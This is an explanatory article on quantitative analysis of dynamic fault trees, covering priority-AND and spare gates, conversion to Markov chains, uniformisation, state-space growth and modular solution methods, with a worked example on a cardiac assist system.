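# Quantifying dynamic fault trees: Markov chains, modular solution and simulation

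## What a dynamic fault tree is and what its analysis computes

A fault tree is a diagram that traces the failure of a whole system back to failures of its components. Its root, called the top event, is the system failure under analysis, such as the loss of a flight-control computer. Its leaves, called basic events, are failures of individual components. The gates between them specify how lower-level failures combine to cause higher-level ones. A dynamic fault tree has extra gates for systems in which it matters what fails first, which components are waiting as spares, or whether one failure causes others. Given failure data for the basic events, an analyst can compute how likely the system is to fail within a given time.

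According to *Fault tree analysis* (Ruijters and Stoelinga, 2015), a survey of more than 150 papers, engineers at Bell Labs developed fault trees in the early 1960s to analyse a ballistic missile. Boeing adopted the method for civil aircraft a few years later, and NASA came to treat it as a key technique after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 (Katoen and Stoelinga, *Boosting Fault Tree Analysis by Formal Methods*). Andrews and Tolo write in *Dynamic and Dependent Tree Theory (D2T2)* that fault tree analysis is still the most common way of predicting system failures in safety-critical industries, although most commercial programs make much the same assumptions as in the 1960s.

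Dynamic fault trees appeared about thirty years after ordinary fault trees. In *Dynamic Fault-Tree Models for Fault-Tolerant Computer Systems*, Dugan, Bavuso and Boyd (1992) fully described gates that they had presented at a symposium in 1990. Computers for critical uses had come to depend on spare processors and automatic recovery, and ordinary fault trees could not express failures that depended on the order of events. Markov chains could, but building one by hand was tedious and error-prone for all but the simplest systems. With the new gates, engineers could draw a fault tree and have a program build the Markov chain from it.

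### Static gates and failure rates

An ordinary, or static, fault tree needs only three kinds of gate. An AND gate fails when all its inputs have failed, an OR gate when at least one has, and a k-out-of-n gate when at least k of its n inputs have. Ruijters and Stoelinga illustrate all three with a partly redundant computer. Its two computing units back each other up, so they feed an AND gate. Each unit stops if its processor, the common power supply or the memory fails, so an OR gate combines these failures. The memory fails when two of its three modules have failed, which is modelled by a 2-out-of-3 gate.

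Every basic event carries a failure-time distribution, and the usual choice is the exponential one. A component with failure rate λ has failed by time t with probability

1 − e^(−λt).

For short times this is close to λt, so λ is roughly the chance of failure per hour. The mean time to failure of such a component is 1/λ. The processing elements in one of the computers that Dugan and colleagues analysed have a failure rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. That gives a mean time to failure of about 9,100 hours, a little over a year, and a chance of about 0.0011 of failing during a ten-hour mission.

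The exponential distribution is memoryless. If a component has survived s hours, the probability that it survives another t hours is e^(−λ(s+t)) / e^(−λs) = e^(−λt), which doesn't depend on s. A processor that has run for 5,000 hours is therefore as likely to fail in the next ten hours as a new one. This assumption is reasonable for electronics that fail at random but poor for anything that wears out. It also makes the dynamic gates mathematically tractable, because the analyst doesn't have to track a component's age.

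Dugan and colleagues also assume that faults occur independently and that nobody repairs the system while it is in use. This independence applies to the faults themselves, so if one failure causes others, the tree has to include that dependency explicitly.

### Why a static tree is easy to solve

In a static tree, whether the system has failed by time t depends only on which components have failed by then. So one can fix t, give each leaf its probability of having failed by that time, and then ignore time. If no component appears twice, one can compute the system's failure probability from the leaves up. An AND gate multiplies the failure probabilities of its inputs, and an OR gate takes one minus the product of their survival probabilities.

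This doesn't work when a component appears under several gates. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the extreme case of an AND gate whose two inputs are the same event, with probability 0.1. The gate fails with probability 0.1, but multiplication gives 0.01. The two standard remedies are cut sets and binary decision diagrams. A tree with three basic events, A, B and C, illustrates both. The system fails if C fails or if A and B both fail, and the probabilities are 0.1 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.05 for C.

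A cut set is a set of components whose joint failure causes the top event, and it is minimal if no smaller subset is also a cut set. The minimal cut sets here are {C} and {A, B}, and their probabilities add up to 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.07. This is slightly too high because it double-counts the case in which all three components fail. The error is negligible when failures are rare, but it can become large. With ten independent minimal cut sets of probability 0.1 each, the sum is 1, while the true value is about 0.65.

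A binary decision diagram avoids the double counting. It is a graph of yes-or-no questions, one component at a time, and each route through it ends in "failed" or "working". Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, construct the diagram for exactly this tree, and it has three routes to failure:

- A works and C has failed: 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045
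- A and B have both failed: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02
- A has failed, B works and C has failed: 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.004

No two of these can happen together, so adding their probabilities gives the exact result, 0.069. The calculation time is proportional to the size of the diagram, which depends on the order of the questions. The diagram can grow exponentially in the worst case, but in practice it usually stays compact. Cut sets are still useful because they show an engineer which combinations of failures to design out.

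### What changes when order matters

A system has a primary unit, a backup that runs alongside it, and a switch that brings the backup into service. If the switch fails and then the primary fails, the backup cannot be brought into service and the system fails. If the primary fails first, the switch brings the backup into service before failing, and the system keeps working. Both sequences correspond to the same cut set, {switch, primary}, and to the same path through a binary decision diagram, even though the system fails only in the first.

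One can still replace the order-dependent part by an AND gate if one accepts a pessimistic answer. Suppose all three components have the same failure rate and each has failed by the end of the mission with probability 0.1. In the static tree, the system fails if the primary and at least one of the other two fail, which has probability 0.1 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.019. The switch and the primary both fail with probability 0.01, and by symmetry the switch fails first in half of those cases, so the harmful order has probability 0.005. Adding 0.01 for failure of the primary and the backup, and subtracting the overlap of 0.1 × 0.005, gives the correct answer of 0.0145. The static tree overstates it by almost a third.

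Spares cause a different difficulty. An unpowered spare cannot fail until it takes over from a failed component, so its probability of having failed by time t depends on that component's history and cannot be written on the leaf as a fixed number.

### The dynamic gates

The priority-AND gate fails only if all its inputs fail, and fail from left to right. The switch and the primary unit above are its standard example, with the switch on the left. This gate can behave in a way no static gate does: a less reliable component may make it more reliable. With equal failure rates the switch eventually turns out to have failed first half the time. Triple the failure rate of the primary and the figure drops to a quarter, because the primary now tends to go before the switch has had time to break. (Of course this says nothing good about the system, where the primary also feeds other gates.)

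A spare gate has a primary component and one or more spares. When the component in use fails, the next available spare takes over. If none is available, the gate fails. Several gates may share a spare, as when one extra processor stands by for three active ones, but once one gate claims the spare, the others cannot use it. Tools differ on several points, including what happens if two gates claim a spare at the same instant.

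Spares come in three kinds, according to how they fail while they wait:

- A cold spare cannot fail of its own accord before it is in use, like a processor that stays unpowered until the system needs it.
- A hot spare fails at the same rate as an active component, like a second processor that runs in parallel with the first.
- A warm spare lies in between, like a processor on partial power.

A component with failure rate λ in use has failure rate dλ while dormant, where the dormancy factor d is 0 for a cold spare, 1 for a hot spare and between 0 and 1 for a warm spare. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the example of a spare tyre, which wears more slowly in the boot than on the wheel.

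A functional dependency has a trigger and a set of dependent components, which all fail at once when the trigger occurs. In a computer whose processors communicate through a network element, losing that element cuts off every attached processor. The dependency runs one way, so a processor can fail without harming the network element. Dugan and colleagues note that a dormant cold spare can fail only through a functional dependency. If there are no repairs, the functional dependency gate is a convenience, since one can replace each dependent component with an OR gate over that component and the trigger.

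The sequence enforcer allows its inputs to fail only from left to right and excludes every other order from the model. It is easy to confuse with the priority-AND gate, whose inputs may fail in any order but which responds to only one of those orders. Dugan and colleagues used the enforcer to model two pairs of processors that share two spares. It keeps both pairs at full strength until two failures have used up the spares. A cold spare gate can usually replace the enforcer, because a cold spare also cannot fail before its predecessor.

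### Unreliability and mean time to failure

Analysis of these trees commonly computes the unreliability, which is the probability that the top event occurs by a given time, and the mean time to failure (MTTF), which is the expected time until the top event occurs.

A primary unit with one spare shows how the mean time to failure depends on the kind of standby. Each unit has a failure rate of λ = 0.001 per hour in use and dλ in standby, and switching always succeeds. While both units are intact, the first failure occurs at a rate of (1 + d)λ. The remaining unit, whichever it is, then fails at rate λ regardless of its age, because the exponential distribution is memoryless. So the mean time to failure of the pair is 1/((1 + d)λ) + 1/λ.

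| Standby | Dormancy factor | Unreliability at 100 hours | Mean time to failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cold | 0 | 0.0047 | 2,000 hours |
| Warm | 0.5 | 0.0069 | 1,667 hours |
| Hot | 1 | 0.0091 | 1,500 hours |

Over a short mission the cold spare roughly halves the risk compared with the hot one, while the mean time to failure improves by only a third. The mean is much more misleading for a single unit with half the failure rate, 0.0005 per hour. Its mean time to failure is 2,000 hours, the same as the cold pair's, but its unreliability at 100 hours is 0.049, ten times that of the cold pair. Unreliability is therefore the right measure for a system with a fixed mission length. The mean time to failure can also be infinite. For example, a priority-AND gate on its own never fails if its inputs fail in the wrong order, and any positive chance of never failing makes the expected time infinite.

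In a real design, cold standby may help less than in this idealised pair. Dugan and colleagues compared hot and cold spares in a parallel computer with sixteen processing elements over ten hours, and found that keeping the spares unpowered lowered the unreliability by about a third. Most of the risk in the hot version came from a second fault occurring while the computer was still recovering from the first, and the choice of standby has only a limited effect on that risk.

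The pair was small enough to solve with a line of algebra, but analysts usually solve larger dynamic trees with a continuous-time Markov chain. Boyd, in *An Introduction to Markov Modeling*, describes such a model as a set of states and the transitions between them. For a fault tree, a state records which components have failed and, where necessary, in what order, and each transition is one more failure. Transitions happen at constant rates that depend only on the present state, not on how the system reached it or how long it has been in it. The unreliability at time t is the probability that the system has reached a state of system failure by t.

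Boyd advises choosing the simplest kind of model that will suffice. A static tree doesn't need a Markov chain, but a dynamic tree often does, and the chain gets large. Katoen and Stoelinga describe trees with hundreds of nodes as common in practice, with chains of millions or even billions of states. Each of the following sections works through one method on one system, starting with the conversion of a small tree into its chain.

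## From a three-component tree to a Markov chain, and why the chain grows so fast

Katoen and Stoelinga illustrate the conversion with a tree of only three basic events, A, B and C. The top event is an OR gate with two inputs: a priority-AND gate with A on the left and B on the right, and a spare gate with B as its primary and C as a warm spare. So the system fails if B fails after A, or if B and C both fail, in either order.

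### The eight states

The components have failure rates α, β and γ when active. C starts as a dormant spare, so its failure rate is initially only dγ, where d is the dormancy factor.

If A fails first, the system keeps working until B fails, which completes the left-to-right order and brings the system down. C may fail before B does, still at the dormant rate dγ because B is in use.

If B fails first, C takes its place and C's failure rate rises from dγ to γ. The priority-AND gate can no longer fail, because B failed before A. A later failure of A has no effect on the system, which fails when C does.

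If C fails first, B has no spare left, so the system fails when B does, whatever happens to A in the meantime.

The table lists every state and transition. Each state's name gives the failures so far in the order they happened, and F stands for system failure. The last column gives results from the later solution for α = β = γ = 0.001 per hour and d = 0.5.

| State | If A fails | If B fails | If C fails | Probability at 100 hours |
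| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | to A at rate α | to B at rate β | to C at rate dγ | 0.7788 |
| A | | to F at rate β | to AC at rate dγ | 0.0819 |
| B | to BA at rate α | | to F at rate γ | 0.0799 |
| C | to CA at rate α | to F at rate β | | 0.0399 |
| AC | | to F at rate β | | 0.0021 |
| CA | | to F at rate β | | 0.0021 |
| BA | | | to F at rate γ | 0.0042 |
| F | | | | 0.0111 |

There are eight states and twelve transitions. (AC and CA have the same future, so a solver could treat them as one state.)

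With these rates, the chain can be solved by hand. The first failure occurs at a total rate of 0.001 + 0.001 + 0.0005 = 0.0025 per hour, so it takes 400 hours on average. After that, exactly one component, either B or C, can bring the system down at any moment, and it always fails at a rate of 0.001 per hour. The system therefore lasts another 1,000 hours on average, so the mean time to failure is 1,400 hours.

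The time to system failure is thus the sum of two independent exponential waits with rates 0.0025 and 0.001. The probability that this sum is at most t is

1 − (0.0025 e^(−0.001t) − 0.001 e^(−0.0025t)) / 0.0015,

which gives an unreliability of 0.0111 at 100 hours. A static version of the tree, with an AND gate in place of the priority-AND gate and a hot spare in place of the warm one, gives 0.0173. It overstates the risk by more than half.

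### The general algorithm

Larger trees need a program. The one that Dugan and colleagues used in 1992, HARP (Hybrid Automated Reliability Predictor), enumerates the failures that leave the system operational and turns each combination into a state. Volk, Junges and Katoen (2016), in *Advancing Dynamic Fault Tree Analysis*, describe a modern version of the procedure in detail. Their program stores a status for every component and every gate. For each spare gate it also stores which input is in use, and for each spare whether it is active or dormant. It then builds the chain as follows:

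1. Start with everything operational, each spare gate using its primary, and the waiting spares dormant.
2. Take a state whose successors are still unknown. For each component that can fail in that state, copy the state and mark the component as failed.
3. Work upwards from the leaves and mark each gate whose failure condition now holds. If a spare gate has lost the input in use, search its other inputs from left to right for one that still works and that no other gate has claimed. If there is none, mark the spare gate as failed.
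4. Discard the copy if it violates the order that a sequence enforcer imposes.
5. Mark as fail-safe any gate that can no longer fail, and mark the nodes whose status no longer matters.
6. Add the resulting state to the chain unless it is there already. Draw a transition to it, with the failure rate that the component had in the old state.

The program repeats steps 2 to 6 until no unexplored state remains. Failures triggered by a functional dependency follow immediately, so they have no rate of their own. States in which the top event has occurred need no successors if the analyst only wants the unreliability or the mean time to failure. Because the model includes no repairs, every transition adds at least one failure. The chain therefore has no loops and the procedure must end, although it may need more time or memory than is available.

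In the small tree, the record for state B contains a fail-safe priority-AND gate and an active spare C. Because of these two entries, the program gives C's next failure the rate γ and ignores the order of A and B from then on.

### From rates to probabilities

A continuous-time Markov chain stays in each state for an exponentially distributed time. The rate of that distribution, called the state's exit rate, is the sum of the rates of all transitions out of the state. When the chain leaves a state, it takes each transition with a probability proportional to its rate. In the example's start state, A fails first with probability 0.001/0.0025 = 0.4.

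The probability of being in a given state changes through inflow from earlier states and outflow to later ones. Write p_s(t) for the probability of being in state s at time t, R(r, s) for the rate from r to s, and E(s) for the exit rate of s. Then

dp_s/dt = Σ_r p_r(t) R(r, s) − p_s(t) E(s).

Each state has one such equation. For state A in the example, it is dp_A/dt = α p_Start − (β + dγ) p_A. All the probability is in the start state at time zero, and the unreliability at time t is p_F(t). The mean time to failure comes from simpler equations that don't involve t. The expected time to failure from state s, m_s, equals 1/E(s) plus the average of m over the possible next states, weighted by the probability of each.

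Closed formulas for p_s(t) soon become unwieldy, so a common approach is to compute it numerically by uniformisation. This method replaces the chain, whose states have different exit rates, with a discrete-time chain whose transitions occur at the times of a single Poisson process (Whitt, 2014, *Continuous-Time Markov Chains*).

To apply it, one chooses a clock rate q at least as large as the highest exit rate. At each tick, the chain moves from s to r with probability R(s, r)/q, and otherwise stays where it is. These extra stays compensate for the fact that the clock ticks too fast for the slower states. The number of ticks by time t follows a Poisson distribution with mean qt, so

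p(t) = Σ_n e^(−qt) (qt)^n / n! × π_n,

where p(t) lists the probabilities of all the states at time t and π_n lists them after n ticks. A computer finds each π_n from the previous one by multiplying along the transitions.

The highest exit rate in the example is 0.0025, so q can be 0.0025, and qt is 0.25 over 100 hours. The first tick always causes one component failure. If the system is still working after that, each later tick makes it fail with probability 0.001/0.0025 = 0.4.

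| Ticks | Probability of that many ticks | Probability that the system has failed | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.77880 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.19470 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.02434 | 0.4 | 0.009735 |
| 3 | 0.00203 | 0.64 | 0.001298 |
| 4 | 0.00013 | 0.784 | 0.000099 |

The products add up to 0.011132. The chance of five or more ticks is 0.000007, so the true value cannot exceed 0.011139. This error bound is a large part of the method's appeal, because an analyst can choose the accuracy in advance and stop adding terms once the bound is small enough.

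The work grows with qt, which becomes a problem when a model mixes fast and slow events. Van Moorsel and Sanders note in *Adaptive uniformization* that the method can take a great deal of computation on such "stiff" models. For example, the parallel computer that Dugan and colleagues analysed recovers from a transient fault in 3.6 seconds on average, a rate of 1,000 per hour, which is about nine million times the failure rate of a processing element. If recovery were a state of the chain, a ten-hour mission would need around 10,000 ticks, even though usually nothing fails. Dugan and colleagues modelled recovery separately and then added its effects to the chain of component failures.

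### Counting the states

If only the set of failed components matters, n components give at most 2ⁿ states, since each component has either failed or not. Each added component doubles this maximum.

If the order of failures also matters, there are many more possibilities. The first failure can be any of the n components, the second any of the remaining n − 1, and so on, so there are n!/(n − k)! histories in which k components have failed. The total number of histories is the sum of these counts for k from 0 to n.

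| Components | Sets of failures | Ordered failure histories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 326 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9,864,101 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

The last column grows faster than exponentially. The three-component tree has sixteen histories but only eight states, because nine of the histories end in system failure and share the state F. The number of sets is also eight, but this is a coincidence.

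A solver needs to distinguish two histories only if they can lead to different futures. Even for a priority-AND gate, it rarely needs the complete order of failures. For a single priority-AND gate over ten components, the solver only has to track the number of failures, from 0 to 10, as long as they have occurred from left to right. Once a component fails out of turn, the gate can no longer fail, so one more state covers everything that follows, and 12 states replace all 9,864,101 histories.

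Several gates over the same components can undo this saving. Suppose each of the 45 pairs among the ten components has its own priority-AND gate. The statuses of these gates then determine which member of every failed pair failed first, and so the complete order of failures. If the top event depends on all of the gates, the solver may have to track nearly every failure order separately until the system fails. Spare gates add a different distinction, because when two gates share a spare, the order of failures determines which gate got it. Real trees fall somewhere between these extremes, and the size of a tree's chain is hard to judge from its drawing.

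The number of states multiplies even when the parts of a system are independent, because any state of one part can occur with any state of the others. Gulati and Dugan (1997), in *A Modular Approach for Analyzing Static and Dynamic Fault Trees*, contrast three independent chains of 1,000 states each with a single chain of 10⁹ states. The three small chains contain all the information about the system's reliability that the large one does.

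### Why building the chain takes longer than solving it

Solving a chain by uniformisation takes about one multiplication per transition at each tick, which computers do very quickly. Building the chain takes far more work per transition, because the program has to copy a state, pass the failure up through the gates, check the spares and restrictions, and search for the result among all the states found so far. In their experiments, Volk and colleagues found that construction took up most of the run time and that calculating the reliability afterwards was very fast.

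Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees*, report timings for designs they developed with BMW. Their largest chain has 5,179,105 states and 84,454,945 transitions. Building it took about 34 minutes, and computing the unreliability over 10,000 hours took 83 seconds.

For more demanding questions, analysing the chain can take longer than building it. For example, Ghadhab and colleagues needed 50 minutes on the same chain to compute how likely the system is to survive if the car may drive for only an hour after losing part of its functions.

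Memory is the other constraint. A transition's rate and destination typically take 16 bytes to store, so the transitions of this chain alone occupy about 1.4 gigabytes. The states and the table for finding duplicates also need memory, and the computer had 8 gigabytes in total.

### How large the chains have become

The size of the Markov chain was already a problem in HARP before the program had any dynamic gates. Bavuso, Dugan and colleagues (1987), in *Analysis of Typical Fault-Tolerant Architectures using Harp*, describe a system of 20 components in seven stages whose chain had 24,533 states and over 335,000 transitions. The model took four to eight hours to run, depending on the computer.

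Dugan and colleagues therefore stopped their chains after a small number of failures and calculated bounds on the answer. For a fighter aircraft's avionics, they stopped after five failures, which left 479 states and 2,517 transitions and still gave bounds within one per cent of each other. But in the parallel processor with cold spares, including a third failure increased the run time from 99 seconds to 84 minutes.

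By 1997 engineers were drawing trees far larger than a Markov solver could handle. Gulati and Dugan mention a fault tree with about 1,600 basic events for the new space station, though only as an example of how large trees get. Nobody could have solved it as one Markov chain, because the number of possible sets of failures among 1,600 components has 482 digits. Gulati and Dugan also criticise the existing tools for converting a whole tree to a Markov chain even when all its gates are static and a binary decision diagram would do.

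The vehicle guidance trees are much smaller than that, but Ghadhab and colleagues believed them to be the largest dynamic trees of real systems in the literature at the time. The largest has 114 basic events, which allow about 2 × 10³⁴ sets of failures. A chain of five million states is tiny by comparison, mostly because Storm, the program they used to compute probabilities on Markov models, applies simplifications before and during construction. Even so, *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) warns that the number of states may explode while the program is translating the tree.

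The number of basic events is a poor guide to the size of the chain. Two of the vehicle designs have 57 basic events, but one has 385 states and the other has 1,153. A design with 58 basic events has only 193 states. Going from five driver-assistance computers to eight raised the number of basic events from 96 to 114 and the number of states from 109,369 to more than five million.

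## The cardiac assist system: solving independent parts separately

When independent parts of a system share one Markov chain, their numbers of states multiply. Giving each part its own chain avoids this, and it works well for the cardiac assist system, a hypothetical device that supports a patient's heart and a common benchmark for dynamic fault trees. *DFTCalc*, a paper by Arnold, Belinfante and colleagues on a program for solving dynamic fault trees, shows the whole tree with its failure rates.

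The device consists of three units under an OR gate:

- The processor unit has a primary processor and a warm spare with a dormancy factor of 0.5. Each fails at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour when active. Both also depend on a crossbar switch and a system supervisor, each with a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. If either of these fails, both processors become unavailable.
- The motor unit has a primary motor and a cold spare, each with a rate of 10⁻⁴, and a switching component with a rate of 10⁻⁶ that turns the spare on. A priority-AND gate covers the case in which the switching component fails before the primary motor.
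- The pump unit has two pumps that share one cold spare, all with a rate of 10⁻⁴. It fails only when all three pumps have failed.

The three units share no components and have no dependencies between them. Each unit is therefore a module and can be solved separately from the other two.

### Solving the three units

The processor unit works at time t if the crossbar switch and the supervisor have both survived and at least one processor has too. The first processor failure occurs at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ + 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ = 7.5 × 10⁻⁵, and the remaining processor then fails at 5 × 10⁻⁵. The unit's survival probability is

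R_processor(t) = e^(−0.00004t) × (3e^(−0.00005t) − 2e^(−0.000075t)).

In the motor unit, the first failure that matters is that of the primary motor or the switching component, at a total rate of 1.01 × 10⁻⁴. After that a single motor keeps the unit going: the spare if the primary failed first, or the primary if the switching component did. Either way it fails at 10⁻⁴, so

R_motor(t) = 101e^(−0.0001t) − 100e^(−0.000101t).

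The pump unit starts with two active pumps, which fail at a total rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The spare then joins the survivor, so the next failure comes at the same rate, and the last pump fails at 10⁻⁴. This gives

R_pump(t) = 4e^(−0.0001t) − (3 + 0.0002t)e^(−0.0002t).

| Part | Unreliability at 1,000 hours | Unreliability at 10,000 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Processor unit | 0.0409 | 0.414 |
| Motor unit | 0.0047 | 0.266 |
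| Pump unit | 0.0006 | 0.205 |
| Whole device | 0.0460 | 0.658 |

At the top OR gate, the three survival probabilities give an unreliability of 1 − 0.95906 × 0.99528 × 0.99941 = 0.0460 at 1,000 hours. Most of it comes from the crossbar switch and the supervisor, which have no backup and a combined failure probability of 0.039.

Arnold and colleagues solved the tree as a single model and obtained 0.0460314, which matches the product to every digit. They list this value under a mission time of 10,000, but their printed rates give 0.658 at that time, so the time in their results is presumably ten times too large.

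The formulas above assume exponential failures, but the method of combining the units does not require that assumption. Elderhalli, Ahmad and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Probabilistic Analysis of Dynamic Fault Trees in HOL4*, used a theorem prover to verify a failure formula for a cardiac assist system whose components can have general failure-time distributions.

Solving the parts separately saves almost nothing for a device this small. If we merge states with the same future behavior, the three chains have 3, 3 and 4 states, or 10 in total, while a joint chain has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 working states and one failed state, or 13 in total. The saving is large only for bigger modules, such as Gulati and Dugan's three chains of 1,000 states.

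### How a program finds the modules

In a drawing with ten components, the modules are easy to see. For larger trees, Gulati and Dugan adopted an algorithm by Dutuit and Rauzy that finds them in a time proportional to the size of the tree. They report that it takes a few milliseconds for several hundred gates and basic events. It works as follows:

1. Walk through the tree from the top, always taking the leftmost input not yet explored, and increase a counter by one at each visit to a node.
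2. For each gate, record the count on arrival and again on returning from its inputs.
3. On reaching a node that the walk has already visited, record the count but do not explore its inputs again.
4. Walk through the tree a second time and collect, for each gate, the earliest and latest counts of any node below it.
5. Mark the gate as the top of a module if both of these lie between its own two counts.

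The test works because a node that also belongs to another part of the tree receives a visit from there, either before the walk arrives at the gate or after it leaves. In the file that Arnold and colleagues print, the inputs of the top gate are the functional dependency, the processors' spare gate, the motor unit and the pump unit, in that order. The walk produces these counts:

| Gate | Arrival | Return | Earliest below | Latest below | Module? |
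| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole device | 1 | 34 | 2 | 33 | yes |
| Functional dependency | 2 | 9 | 3 | 12 | no |
| Crossbar switch or supervisor | 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 | yes |
| Processor spare gate | 10 | 13 | 7 | 12 | no |
| Motor unit | 14 | 23 | 15 | 22 | yes |
| Motor priority-AND gate | 15 | 18 | 16 | 20 | no |
| Motor spare gate | 19 | 22 | 17 | 21 | no |
| Pump unit | 24 | 33 | 25 | 32 | yes |
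| Spare gate of pump A | 25 | 28 | 26 | 31 | no |
| Spare gate of pump B | 29 | 32 | 27 | 31 | no |

The motor and pump units pass the test, but the gates inside them fail it because they share the primary motor and the spare pump. The algorithm misses the processor unit because the walk first reaches the processors through the functional dependency, at counts 7 and 8, before it reaches their spare gate.

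This one miss would make Gulati and Dugan's program convert the entire tree to a single chain instead of solving its parts separately. The program treats a gate as dynamic if one of its inputs is dynamic and not a module, and here that gate is the top one. Basgöze, Volk and colleagues note in *BDDs Strike Back* (2022) that functional dependencies and sequence enforcers require small changes to the algorithm. For this device, redrawing the tree is enough. Since a failure of the crossbar switch or the supervisor always disables both processors, these two components and the spare gate can go under a common OR gate, which is then a module.

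### DIFTree and Galileo

DIFTree, Gulati and Dugan's program from the University of Virginia, finds the modules and solves them from the bottom of the tree to the top. It uses a binary decision diagram for a static module and a Markov chain for a dynamic one. It then replaces each solved module with a single basic event that has the same failure probability at the mission time.

For the redrawn cardiac tree at 1,000 hours, a binary decision diagram gives a failure probability of 0.0392 for the crossbar switch and supervisor, and a Markov chain gives 0.0018 for the processors' spare gate. Two more chains solve the motors and the pumps. This leaves a static tree with four basic events.

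Gulati and Dugan also reanalysed the fighter avionics system whose Markov chain Dugan and colleagues had truncated after five failures. DIFTree found seven modules, two of them inside a third, and solved the tree without truncation. According to Gulati and Dugan, no commercial tool of the time could have solved the full chain. DIFTree's successor was Galileo, which Dugan (2000) describes as a prototype that finds modules automatically and chooses between the same two methods.

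A module cannot always be replaced by an event with a single probability. In fault-tolerant computers, some faults defeat the recovery mechanism and bring down the whole system, however many spares remain. Gulati and Dugan call these uncovered failures. If a module can fail in this way, the event that replaces it must also include the share of the module's failures that are uncovered. Otherwise, the program treats every failure of the module as one that redundancy elsewhere can absorb, which made the calculated unreliability far too low in their example.

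### Why DIFTree doesn't split below a dynamic gate

DIFTree ignores any modules below a dynamic gate and converts everything under that gate to one Markov chain. A static gate can be solved using only the probability that each input has failed by time t. The output of a priority-AND gate also depends on when the inputs fail, which a single probability for each input doesn't specify.

The cold standby pair from the first section, with a rate of 0.001 per hour for each unit, shows how large the error can be. Its unreliability at 100 hours is 0.0047. If the pair is the left input of a priority-AND gate and a single component with the same rate is the right input, the gate's exact failure probability at 100 hours is 0.000147. Replacing the pair with an exponential component that has the same unreliability at 100 hours gives 0.000219, which is about 50% too high. The pair tends to fail late because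 its two units have to fail in succession, and this leaves the right-hand component less time to fail after it.

Kabir, Aslansefat and colleagues (2020) accept an error of this kind in *A Hybrid Modular Approach for Dynamic Fault Tree Analysis*. They solve a static module below a dynamic gate, convert its probability into a failure rate, and replace the module with a single component that has that rate. They use Petri nets for the dynamic parts, which are graphs in which tokens move between places to represent changes of state. In one of their examples, the top event has a probability of 0.028956 with this shortcut and 0.028969 without it, a difference of less than 0.05 per cent. The effect of the error depends on how much the dynamic gate contributes to the top event, so the two results won't be this close for every tree.

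However, the modular method can save a lot of time. Kabir and colleagues could not solve the whole tree for an aircraft fuel system on a laptop because there were too many states. A high-performance computer solved it in 747 seconds on average. The modular method took only seconds and gave the same failure probability, 0.049 for 100 hours.

### The revival in Storm

By 2022, DIFTree and Galileo had both been unavailable for more than a decade, so Basgöze and colleagues built the method into Storm-dft, the fault-tree part of the Storm program. Their version keeps the largest modules it needs for the dynamic gates, solves each with a Markov chain, and solves the remaining static tree with a binary decision diagram. It stores the chains so it can reuse them for other points in time.

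They compared three ways of computing the unreliability of 124 dynamic trees. The first built a single chain for the whole tree. The second, Storm's older modular method, could split off only direct inputs of the top gate and used chains even for static parts. The third was the new method. Each run was limited to five minutes and 30 gigabytes of memory.

The new method solved nearly all the trees within a second and was often several orders of magnitude faster than using the single chain. It differed most clearly from the older modular method on trees in which Basgöze and colleagues had replaced one basic event of a large static tree with a small dynamic tree. The new method solved these within 0.1 seconds, while the older one took up to 100 seconds. Even for 1,000 points in time, the new method needed less than a second on most of the 124 trees.

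The choice of trees helped the method. Of the 124, 40 were static trees with one small dynamic part added. They had up to 1,574 basic events but only three dynamic gates. Basgöze and colleagues also adapted eight railway trees to contain modules and removed irrelevant functional dependencies from eight vehicle guidance trees. The other 68, from the University of Twente's public collection of risk models, *FFORT*, are a better guide to what an analyst can expect. These trees had between 6 and 87 basic events before the split and between 1 and 50 afterwards. A tree with one basic event left was a single dynamic module from the start, so the method could not have shortened its solution.

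Basgöze and colleagues argue that most real trees have a favourable shape, because dynamic gates usually describe individual subsystems near the bottom and static gates combine them near the top. The cardiac assist system's tree has this shape.

### When splitting doesn't help

A single shared component can merge modules. If one battery powered the cardiac device's motors and pumps and appeared under both units in the tree, neither unit would be a module any longer. Under DIFTree's rule, the top gate would become dynamic, and the program would build one Markov chain for the whole tree. Leaving the battery out of the tree would be worse. The algorithm would still report separate modules, but the product of their survival probabilities would be wrong because a battery failure could stop both units at once.

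A dynamic gate at the top has the same effect in DIFTree, even if its inputs are independent. The method also helps little if most components belong to one large dynamic module. Basgöze and colleagues suggest approximating such modules but leave this to future work.

The mean time to failure of the cardiac device cannot be calculated from the means of its three units alone. Those are about 15,900 hours for the processor unit, 19,900 for the motor unit and 20,000 for the pump unit. If all three had exponential failure times with these means, the device would last about 6,100 hours on average. The correct figure is about 8,600, because redundant units rarely fail early. Calculating it requires multiplying the three survival probabilities at every time and integrating the product. A program can approximate that integral from many points in time, as Storm-dft does for static trees, but it then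 has to solve every module at each point.

### Finding the critical components

Engineers also want to know which component to improve. A common measure is the Birnbaum index, which is the probability that the system fails if a component has failed, minus the probability that the system fails if that component works. Kabir and colleagues point out that most modular methods can't compute this index, because replacing a module with a substitute event removes the components inside it.

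They solve the component's module twice, once with the component failed and once with it working, and pass both results up the tree. For example, the motor unit's unreliability at 1,000 hours is 0.0952 if its switching component has failed from the start and 0.0047 if that component can't fail. Combining these with the unchanged results for the processors and pumps gives a device unreliability of 0.1327 in the first case and 0.0460 in the second. The index is the difference, about 0.087. Only the smallest chain that contains the component needs solving again.

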